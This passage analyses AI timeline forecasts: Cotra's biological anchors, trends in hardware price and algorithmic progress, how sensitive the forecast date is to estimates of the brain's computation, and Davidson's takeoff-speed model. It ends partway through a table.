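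Nobody knows when hardware will stop getting cheaper. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and world GDP was then about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as world GDP by about 2080, so the fall in hardware prices must slow well before then unless factories stop getting more expensive.

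*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* considers several slowdowns, in which the yearly fall in prices shrinks to 5% of its current rate by 2030, 2050 or 2200. If the rate decays exponentially, all future gains add up to about a third of what the current rate would produce by that date. Starting in 2020 at 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a slowdown by 2030 leaves only 0.4 OOMs of improvement, or a factor of 2.5. A slowdown by 2050 leaves 1.2 OOMs, or a factor of 16. The paper also considers spending ceilings of $1 billion and $100 billion. At the current rate of price decline, with economic growth included, falling hardware prices would take about 15 years to make up the difference between them.

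Growth in the performance of AI chips per dollar has shown no sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI finds that it has been 49% a year since 2023, faster than the 32% in Cotra's projection.

A ceiling on spending could also slow the improvement of algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. Cotra projects the two separately, but in a standard economic model of ideas, which Charles Jones published in 1995, they are linked:

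**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute that researchers use to improve them. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means that progress responds more strongly to extra compute. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

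**growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E**

If research compute starts growing half as fast, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too. On this model, Cotra's projection is too optimistic about the years after spending levels off and may be too pessimistic about the years before, when budgets are growing quickly.

### Does the forecast only assume better hardware?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue indefinitely. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any method, even one as inefficient as simulating evolution. To support this, nostalgebraist changed only the model's hardware forecast. With Cotra's predicted improvement of about seven orders of magnitude, the model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100.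 The chance falls to 52% with about three orders of magnitude and 34% with no improvement.

These figures support only part of the objection. More than half of the 78% depends on cheaper hardware, and without it the model does not reach a median date this century. But the remaining 34% requires no hardware progress. The probability also changes gradually, by about six percentage points per OOM, as one would expect when the possible requirements span about 20 OOMs.

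Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like no meteor hitting the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating when transformative AI will arrive if those assumptions hold. He adds that developers seem on track to build human-level AI before Moore's law breaks down. The meteor comparison is too generous to Cotra, because chip prices are far more likely to stop falling this century than a meteor is to hit. His point about timing is stronger, because a slowdown in 2060 can't affect a date in the 2030s.

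Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost as an aside, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander now considers this the more important criticism.

### Expected and measured growth

Alexander's comparison uses figures from Epoch that John Crox collected for a 2025 report card on Davidson's model. In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the expected rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

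The measured 10.7 is, with some rounding, the product of 3.6 times more physical compute and 3.0 times better algorithms. Alexander uses 3.6 for two growth rates that readers can easily confuse: the growth in *effective* compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, and the growth in *physical* compute that Epoch measured. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also applies Epoch's data to Davidson's model, gives about 12-fold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. The expected figure depends on the period, because Cotra's inputs imply faster growth before 2025 than after.

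Alexander blames algorithmic progress for most of the error. Cotra and Davidson expected about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. He thinks they were close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, which would also mean that the superforecasters were much too low on spending. His figures support blaming algorithms for most of the error. The ratio of measured to expected growth is 10.7 ÷ 3.6, or 0.47 OOMs a year, and algorithms account for 3 ÷ 1.3, or 0.36 OOMs, which is about three quarters of the total. With the 12 and 2.5 from *Takeoff speeds update*, the total error is 0.68 OOMs a year, and the same algorithmic error explains only about half of it.

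Physical compute may also have grown faster than Alexander's figure suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more and better chips and longer training runs. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. Alexander's lower figure may reflect companies' plans for the next few years, which Crox's data from Epoch also included. Even with the lower figure, Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI.

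### One study of image classifiers

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra says she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her forecast.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy that AlexNet had reached in 2012. The most efficient, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's from 2013, which covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. She relied on Christiano's reading of it, which gave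 halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed for a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but could not do this for a transformative model because nobody had trained one yet. Gains would have to carry over from other tasks. Halving the total compute might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

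Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and her reliance on the image classifiers accounts for the rest. The study's 16-month halving time is a gain of about 70% a year, or 0.23 OOMs, compared with 0.11 for her 30% and 0.48 for the measured 200%. If she had used the study's result unchanged, her estimate would still have been less than half the measured rate.

Alexander attributes this to matching AlexNet being an easy task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers can still remove plenty of waste on hard tasks, but they have already made the obvious improvements on easy ones and have little compute left to save. Measuring progress against an old, low threshold can also miss techniques that help only in larger models. Cotra expected a narrow benchmark to exaggerate progress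 because researchers could target it directly, but this effect seems to have been smaller than the one Alexander describes.

Marius Hobbhahn had predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she treated the halving times for price and algorithms as fixed numbers instead of giving them probability distributions, which made the forecast overconfident. Alexander suggests that with distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress and left more room for very early dates.

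### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates now differ more widely than they did when Cotra wrote:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | OOMs a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3× | 0.11 | 32 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7× | 0.23 | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, training compute for a set performance | 2.8× | 0.45 | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, cost of running open models | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
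| Dario Amodei's guess | 4× | 0.60 | 6 months |
| MIRI, catching up with a known capability | about 60× | 1.76 | 2 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the estimates from Epoch, *The Price of Progress* and Amodei. Their close agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they come from different kinds of evidence. Epoch estimates the compute needed for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of using a model. It includes only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the fall in hardware costs. But a developer could make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, and the date of the first human-level system depends on training. Amodei's figure is a guess, though as head of the AI company Anthropic he can see results that outsiders can't.

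The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research organisation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of capability. For each score, the researcher finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fits a line to the decline in compute. The 60-fold figure is a subjectively weighted average of these slopes. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the researcher prefers the median slope because outliers affect it less. Three of the middle capability levels give gains of 16 to 26 times a year. The data leave out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, and the researcher expects this to make the estimate too low.

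The compute needed to reach a given level of capability can't fall 60-fold a year for long. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. After five years at that rate, a developer could match it with about 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a fraction of a second. If the requirement fell threefold a year instead, the same chip would need about five days at full speed. The MIRI figure more plausibly describes the period soon after a capability first appears, when other developers know it is possible and may be able to learn from the first developer's methods or outputs. Forecasters need the rate for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, which can't be measured directly from existing models.

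Multiplying yearly gains also assumes that they apply to the same tasks. If one year's improvements mainly help with mathematics and the next year's with programming, two threefold gains don't produce a ninefold gain in either. A forecaster who multiplies them will overestimate growth in effective compute, and the error increases with the length of the projection.

*Simplified bio-anchors* avoids the problem by leaving out algorithmic progress. It assumes that by the time AI developers have as much compute as nature used, they will be about as good as nature at turning compute into intelligence. If that point is 20 years and six OOMs of algorithmic progress away, today's algorithms must be far worse than nature's, and future progress only makes up the difference. Cotra told the author that she found this reasonable. The forecast then doesn't need an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress,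 but it does need a guess about how efficient the eventual algorithms will be, and the analysis allows for a factor of 100 in either direction.

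## How far a revised brain figure moves the date

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates of the brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A forecaster who moves from the bottom of that range to the top will get a later date. A short formula gives the delay from the size of the revision, the growth rate of effective compute, and how strongly the training requirement depends on the brain figure.

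### The formula

The number of years until enough compute is available for training equals the remaining gap, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), divided by the growth rate in OOMs per year. Revising the brain figure changes the training requirement, and therefore the gap, but doesn't change the growth rate.

Suppose a forecaster raises the brain figure by *r* OOMs, and each of these adds ε OOMs to the training requirement. The number ε is the elasticity. The distance to the threshold grows by ε × *r*, so the date moves by:

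**shift in years = ε × r ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

The shift in the date does not depend on present compute or the original requirement. Two forecasters whose dates are thirty years apart will therefore agree on the shift if they use the same elasticity and the same constant growth rate.

An error in the growth rate multiplies the whole wait. If growth is half as fast as expected, a 4-year wait becomes 8 years and a 20-year wait becomes 40. A tenfold error in the brain figure, by contrast, adds one OOM to the growth required in both cases. The brain figure therefore matters most, relative to the growth rate, when the threshold is close.

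### How strongly each anchor responds

Cotra's anchors use the brain figure in different ways, so they have different elasticities:

| Anchor | Weight | Where the brain figure enters | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Operations per second while growing up | 1 |
| Neural network, all three horizons | 65% | Size of the model, and through it the amount of data | 1.8 |
| Genome | 10% | Operations per second only | 1 |
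| Evolution | 10% | Not directly, since the estimate uses worms | 0 or 1 |

For the lifetime anchor, training compute is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by 10⁹ seconds. A tenfold increase in the brain figure therefore raises the requirement tenfold, an elasticity of 1. Cotra then multiplies the result by 1,000, which doesn't change the elasticity. A downward revision has less effect than an elasticity of 1 implies, because she also reduces the probability she gives to requirements that companies could already have met.

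In the neural-network anchors, the brain figure sets F, the model's FLOP per subjective second. Cotra divides F by about 30 to get the number of parameters, and the amount of data grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. With the horizon length H and the constant K unchanged, the training requirement becomes:

**F × H × K × (F ÷ 30)^0.8 = constant × F^1.8**

The exponent is the elasticity, which Cotra rounds up to about two.

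The genome anchor uses the same formula but takes the number of parameters from the length of human DNA. A higher brain figure therefore increases the compute needed for each data point but not the number of data points, which brings the elasticity back to 1.

The effect on the evolution anchor depends on why the forecaster revised the brain figure. Cotra estimates a nematode's brain computation at 10⁴ FLOP/s because the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. If the human figure rises because people have more synapses than estimated, neither the nematode figure nor the anchor changes. If it rises because each spike takes more computation to model, the same correction applies to nematodes, and the anchor rises in proportion.

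The reason for the revision also matters for the neural-network anchors. The number of parameters rises with F only because Cotra assumes the model will have the same ratio of computation to parameters as ordinary networks. A higher synapse count is a much stronger reason to expect more parameters than a higher estimate of the computation per synapse. Only one of the four OOMs in Carlsmith's range comes from the number of synapses, and the other three come from firing rates and the FLOP per spike. If the training requirement rose by 1.8 OOMs for the synapse OOM and by 1 for each of the others, it would rise by 4.8 OOMs in total, compared with 7.2 in Cotra's model.

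A revision moves the median of the combined forecast by an average of these elasticities, weighted by how much probability each anchor contributes near the median. The medium-horizon network contributes most there, so the average is closer to 1.8 than to 1.

### A revision of four orders of magnitude

The table shows how many years the date moves if the brain figure goes from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s:

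| Yearly growth in effective compute | OOMs a year | Shift if ε = 1 | Shift if ε = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7×, measured | 1.03 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 3.6×, expected | 0.56 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 2.4×, Cotra's inputs after 2025 | 0.385 | 10 years | 19 years |
| 1.8×, Cotra's inputs once spending reaches its ceiling | 0.25 | 16 years | 29 years |
| 1.03×, economic growth alone | 0.013 | about 310 years | about 560 years |

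At the measured growth rate, moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other shifts the date by four to seven years. A forecaster who uses his central figure of 10¹⁵ and is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction would be off by two to three and a half years. The same error could have shifted a forecast based on Cotra's inputs by nine years, so faster growth has made the date less sensitive to the brain figure.

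The lower rows matter because how far the date moves depends on the growth rate between the old date and the new one. Present growth is a poor guide to that rate if spending reaches a ceiling between the two dates.

### When spending stops growing

With Cotra's inputs and a $1 billion training run in 2025, the rough calculation from the previous section gives a date of about 2045 for the medium-horizon network. Growth is 0.385 OOMs a year until spending reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s, and 0.25 after that. Raising the brain figure to 10¹⁷ adds 3.6 OOMs to the requirement, which take 14 years at the slower rate and move the date to 2059. Lowering the figure to 10¹³ removes 3.6 OOMs, but the date is only about ten years earlier, in 2035, because most of them fall in the period of faster growth.

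If the brain figure is much higher, the other limits in her model keep developers from meeting the compute requirement this century. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance of being exceeded, the requirement rises by 10.8 OOMs. By 2070, when gains from algorithms and hardware have both run out, developers would still be about five OOMs short. Economic growth of 3% a year would take another four centuries to make up the difference.

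A revised brain figure would move the date further if compute growth slowed. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing while chips kept improving by 49% a year per dollar, physical compute would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If growth in researchers' compute slowed equally, Jones's model of ideas implies that algorithmic progress would eventually slow in the same proportion, from 0.48 OOMs a year to about 0.15. Physical compute and algorithms together would then add 0.32 OOMs a year. At that rate, raising the brain figure from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would delay the date by 12 years with an elasticity of 1 and by 22 with an elasticity of 1.8, about three times as much as before the slowdown.

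### Revising the information rate

Revising an information rate moves a forecast's date only if the forecast uses that rate. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a machine needs as many bits of training data as a person handles in 10⁹ seconds. The machine then needs 10¹⁰ bits at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, or 10¹⁸ bits at 10⁹ bits per second, which is roughly the capacity of one eye's cones. If the machine does a fixed amount of computation on each bit, switching from the lower rate to the higher one raises the training requirement by eight orders of magnitude. The date then moves later by about 14 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or 8 years at 10.7-fold.

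The same revision does not change Cotra's lifetime anchor, which is calculated by multiplying FLOP/s by seconds and does not depend on bits. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10¹⁴ operations per bit if it handles 10 bits per second, and 10⁶ if it handles 10⁹. Either way, it performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime. The estimate shifts by eight OOMs only if the forecaster changes the number of bits but neglects to adjust the computation per bit in the opposite direction.

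The revision doesn't affect the neural-network anchors either. Their data requirement comes from the observed relation between a network's size and the number of examples it needs. The closest thing to an information rate in Cotra's model is the number of times per second that the network processes an input, which she puts at 0.1 to 10. She bases this partly on people speaking about 2.5 words a second and reacting in about a quarter of a second. Revising the number of bits per word doesn't change how fast people speak, so her range stays the same.

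If she did raise this number tenfold, the training compute requirement would fall and the date would move earlier, even though the brain would be assumed to run faster. The same FLOP per second, spread over ten times as many inputs, implies a tenth as many parameters. A network of that size needs 6.3 times less data, so training compute falls by 0.8 OOMs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do use a sensory information rate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimate that about a million nerve fibres each carry 100 bits per second into the brain. The total is 10⁸ bits per second, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits over thirty years of waking life, which is 10,000 times the data used to train GPT-3. They apply that factor, along with others for the complexity of neurons and the efficiency of hardware,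 to an estimate by the chipmaker Cerebras, and get a training requirement of 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

If they had used 10 bits per second instead, their requirement would have been ten million times smaller, at 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At their price for computing, the cost of training would fall from about $56 quadrillion to under $6 billion. But the model would then learn from about a thousandth as much data as GPT-3, and no existing method could make a brain-sized network work with so little. Their second estimate, from the lifetime anchor, uses no information rate and comes to 10³⁰ FLOP. That is almost five OOMs below their original requirement, a wider gap than Carlsmith's entire range for the brain.

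### Changing several inputs

The calculations so far vary one input and hold the rest fixed. This approach is easy to follow and helps show which inputs deserve more research, but it misses interactions between them. The table below repeats the rough calculation for the medium-horizon network, changing both the brain figure and the rate of algorithmic progress since 2020. It uses Cotra's projections for spending and prices but leaves out her limit on the total gain from algorithms.

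| Algorithmic progress | Brain at 10¹³ | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | 2035 | 2045 | 2059 |
| 3× a year | 2028 | 2032 | 2037 |

Revising the brain figure moves the date by about 25 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, but by less than ten at the measured rate. A test that varies one input at a time can't reveal this difference, because its result depends on the values at which the other inputs are held.

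Forecasters use Monte Carlo sampling to cover the combinations of input values. They give each input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting distribution of dates gives a median and the chance of human-level AI by a given year. The average date is less useful, because a few draws that combine a very high brain figure with a spending ceiling can put the threshold centuries away.

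Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research considered Cotra's model overconfident because it used distributions for the training requirement but not for growth. In the table above, a forecaster who uses only the first row finds no date before 2034. One who treats all six dates as equally likely finds a one-in-three chance of a date before then, with the same uncertainty about the brain figure.

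Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, wanted distributions that also change over time. If a forecaster draws a growth rate at random but keeps it constant for the rest of the century, the forecast leaves out the possibility that spending grows quickly for a few years and then stops. As the spending example shows, that possibility greatly affects how much the brain figure matters.

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast alongside her best guess, and tools that let readers change the inputs. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model still gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI as early as the median that forecasters now favour. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, treats the model's most aggressive and most conservative estimates as a 90% confidence interval for the median. Readers could mistake this for an interval for the date itself,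 which must be wider because half of the probability lies on each side of the median.

Simple versions of sampling draw each input independently, which can understate the overall uncertainty. If Cotra's F and her number of parameters rise and fall together, an uncertainty of one OOM in each produces an uncertainty of 1.8 OOMs in training compute. If the forecaster draws them independently, high values of one are often paired with low values of the other, and the combined uncertainty is only √(1² + 0.8²), or about 1.3 OOMs. Spending and algorithmic progress probably rise together too, since larger budgets pay for more experiments, so treating them as independent would make both very early and very late dates look too unlikely.

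When the brain figure changes, other inputs may move in the opposite direction. Costa's comparison suggested that AI could match some honeybee abilities with a thousandth of the bee's computation. If neuroscientists discovered that every synapse does 100 times more computation than Carlsmith assumed, the bee's brain figure would also rise 100-fold, and the AI systems would appear 100,000 times more efficient than bees. A forecaster who accepted the comparison would have to raise the human figure 100-fold but also reduce Cotra's tenfold allowance for inefficient software, perhaps by the same factor, so the machine's estimated FLOP/s might hardly change.

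Cotra makes a related check by comparing AI models with animals. Her framework implies that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she finds roughly consistent with what they could do. If every animal's figure were 100 times higher and the allowance for software stayed the same, those models would rank far below bees. A test that changes only the brain figure leaves out this comparison, so it exaggerates the effect of a revision that applies to all brains. The test is still appropriate for a revision that applies only to people, such as a new count of human synapses.

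A sampler can include such correlations, but someone has to choose their strength, usually by guessing. Sampling also can't reveal an error in the model's structure. Cotra's model left out AI that helps with AI research, and varying its inputs would not have exposed the omission. Davidson added this effect, which by Astral Codex Ten's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Scott Alexander tested the model by removing parts of it instead of changing its numbers. He found in Astral Codex Ten that the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result on its own. This is good evidence that the median doesn't depend on Cotra's more unusual anchors, including the one for evolution. It is little help in judging the tails of the forecast, which come largely from the anchors he removed. The simplified forecast is also slightly more sensitive to the brain figure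 than the original, because the remaining anchor has an elasticity of 1.8, the highest of the set.

Alexander also argues that the choice between horizons matters little compared with algorithmic progress, because the whole forecast spans about twelve OOMs. This argument holds better at the measured growth rate than at the one Cotra used. The medians for her short and long horizons are seven OOMs apart, a gap that takes 7 years to cover at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year but 18 years at the 2.4-fold rate that her inputs imply after 2025.

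### When the machine has to be cheap to run

Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, give the brain figure much more weight because they forecast a different event. They ask whether AI will do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. They break this into ten steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, is that the cost of running AI equivalent to one person falls below $25 an hour.

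Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about five orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure. Three of these come from the complexity of neurons, which they estimate from a deep network that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate a simulated neuron. The other two come from counting the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare Carlsmith's method of counting only spikes to measuring a file's size by counting its 1s. The comparison is fair if a machine has to recalculate every neuron's state continuously, which Carlsmith thinks engineers could avoid.

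They then assume that an H100 chip delivers about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour. Dividing the requirement by the chip's speed gives the number of chips, and multiplying by $2.50 gives the hourly cost. They estimate that chips have recently been improving by about 27% a year per dollar. At that rate, the required FLOP/s translates into the following costs and waits:

| FLOP/s needed | Cost per hour in 2023 | Years until it costs $25 |
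|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | 19 |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | 39 |
| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | 48 |

The elasticity here is only 1, since a machine that needs ten times the computation costs ten times as much to run. But the growth rate is also much lower. A developer can meet a higher training requirement by spending more or training for longer, but neither makes the machine cheaper to run. That leaves hardware improvement, at about 0.1 OOMs a year, so a revision of four OOMs moves the date by 39 years instead of the four to thirteen in the earlier calculations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect roughly this rate to continue, with chips improving by a factor of 10 to 100 over fifteen years.

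A fixed deadline makes the forecast more sensitive to the brain estimate. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives an 80% chance that the machine will need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and chips improve by a factor of about 30, the probability of meeting the $25 limit by 2043 is 17%, close to the paper's own 16%. Centring the curve on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ instead raises the probability to 79%. Centring it on 10¹⁸, the rough figure implied by the smaller neuron model of 2023, gives 44%.

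Their overall conclusion changes less, because the other nine steps multiply to 2.5%. With 79% for running costs, the total rises from 0.4% to 2%. A lower brain figure should also raise the 46% chance Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give that manufacturers will produce enough chips and power, since they accept that this would be easy if the machine needed little computation. Setting that step to 100% as well brings the total to about 4%. A lower brain figure would therefore raise the total above the "<1%" in their title, but it would not make transformative AI by 2043 likely on their other assumptions.

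Much of the remaining disagreement concerns software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for software that needs far less computation than the brain, but they treat it as a one-time uncertainty, not a yearly improvement. *The Price of Progress* found that better algorithms made open models about three times cheaper to run each year at a given level of performance. If that continued for human-level AI, hardware and software together would gain 0.58 OOMs a year, and a revision of four OOMs would move the date by 7 years instead of 39. Nobody has yet shown how far such savings can go before a system becomes too small to do the work.

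## What the brain figure does to takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of people's work to doing all of it. In a fast takeoff, governments, companies and safety researchers would have little time to react. A revised brain figure can move the forecast date of human-level AI by years, but the simplest estimate of takeoff speed doesn't depend on it. The figure does matter once forecasters consider how much harder it is to automate all work than a modest share, how much more developers can still spend, and how many AI researchers their chips can run.

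### What Davidson's model calculates

Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks a starting point of 5% would be too low, because one success such as driverless cars could account for it, and 50% would be too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

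The measure covers what AI could do, so it leaves out delays caused by regulation or wary customers. It also stops at human level. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses "takeoff" for the period after that, when AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them.

The model works in four steps:

1. Set the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's central figure is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He takes a median of 10³⁵ from Cotra's anchors and adds one OOM, because full automation is a harder target than transformative AI.
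2. Set the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 4 OOMs, so AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10³² FLOP.
3. For each period, calculate the effective compute of the largest training run. This determines what share of tasks AI can do.
4. Let AI take over that share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Software, chips and budgets then grow faster in the next period, and the model returns to step 3.

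### Why the brain figure cancels

Without the fourth step, takeoff takes:

**years = log₁₀(requirement for 100% of tasks ÷ requirement for 20%) ÷ OOMs of growth per year**

With an elasticity of 1.8, a tenfold increase in the brain figure raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁷·⁸. If the same elasticity applies to 20% automation, that requirement rises from 10³² to 10³³·⁸, so the ratio between the two is still 10⁴. Takeoff starts and ends later, but it still takes eight years at growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. At the faster rate measured since 2020, about one OOM a year, it would take four years regardless of the brain figure.

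Some of the evidence for the size of the gap also doesn't depend on the brain's FLOP/s. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's work, uses studies of brain volume and IQ to estimate that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10%, or 110 points, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. If AI scaled the same way and training compute grew with the square of a model's size, two OOMs of training compute would be enough to cross the gap. The calculation compares human brains with one another, so it gives the same answer whether a brain performs 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

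The comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, although machines are far better at some tasks than others. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. Davidson therefore also looks at how AI performance varies with training compute. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about 5 OOMs, might cross the gap. Extrapolations of GPT models' scores suggest 4 to 5 OOMs between the first language benchmark they would master and the last.

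The difficulty of automating only part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap. If companies have to reorganise their work to use an AI that does half a job, they may wait for one that can do nearly all of it. Davidson settles on 4 OOMs and considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. At half an OOM a year, that range gives takeoffs of 2 to 16 years.

### How automated research shortens takeoff

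In the full model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on research effort instead of growing at a constant rate. Each doubling of cumulative chip research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Davidson assumes that once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, governments and companies will "wake up" to its value and invest more. Budgets then grow by about 25% a year for software research and about 17% for chip research.

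AI adds to this effort by doing research itself. If it takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) times as fast. Automating half the tasks at least doubles the speed. AI can also do its tasks in much greater volume than people did, though the tasks left to people still limit the overall speed. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, unlimited AI would make research 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³ times as fast, or eight times as fast when *x* is one half.

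A simple calculation shows what this does to takeoff. Suppose that, with people doing all the research, AI would take over tasks at a steady rate and need one unit of time to go from none to all. Going from 20% to 100% would take 0.8 units. Now suppose that the rate is divided by *u*, the share of tasks people still do, so that it doubles when they do half. The time needed becomes:

**∫₀^0.8 u du = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32**

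Automated research makes takeoff 2.5 times faster. Davidson finds about the same ratio in his simulations. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without automated research and 5 with it. The 12 years is longer than the simple estimate of eight years because the simulation includes bottlenecks. The factor of 2.5 depends on where takeoff starts and how much automation helps, not on the brain figure.

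Feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the training requirement. Davidson compares his model with Cotra's for three requirements, widening the gap as the requirement rises:

| Requirement for full automation | Gap | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement by six orders of magnitude delays the date by 19 years with Cotra's method and by 12 years with Davidson's. With an elasticity of 1.8, raising the brain computation estimate by 3.3 orders of magnitude raises the requirement by that amount.

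### A larger requirement suggests a larger gap

The cancellation works only if the gap stays the same when the requirement changes, and Davidson doesn't expect it to. His best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude if full automation needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rises to 5 or 6 if it needs 10³⁸ or more.

A low requirement, such as 10³⁰ FLOP, leaves little room for a large gap. The largest training run when he wrote used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5.5 OOMs less. AI was clearly not close to doing 20% of cognitive work, so the threshold for 20% had to be well above that run, and the gap well under 5.5 OOMs. A very high requirement would suggest that some tasks need long training horizons, while AI could still learn many valuable tasks with short ones. The two kinds of task would then need very different amounts of training compute.

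The brain figure also affects how much faster spending can grow than the supply of chips. A developer can enlarge a training run by using a bigger share of the world's chips, without waiting for factories to make more. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that this could have increased the largest run by 3 to 4 OOMs in 2022, up to a practical limit of about 10% of the world's yearly computing capacity. It projects that this room will shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, because spending on the largest run is growing faster than the stock of chips. A low brain figure makes takeoff happen earlier, when more of this room is left. In an extreme case, one company could buy most of a leading manufacturer's output for a year and make its next run 100 times larger.

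The table below combines these effects, still without automated research. It uses the elasticity of 1.8 and fills in the gaps between Davidson's guesses. He estimates that after investors wake up, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year while developers can still increase their share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 once they no longer can.

| Brain figure | Requirement | Gap | Room to increase the share of chips | Takeoff |
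|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10³²·⁴ | 3.1 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 4.4 years |
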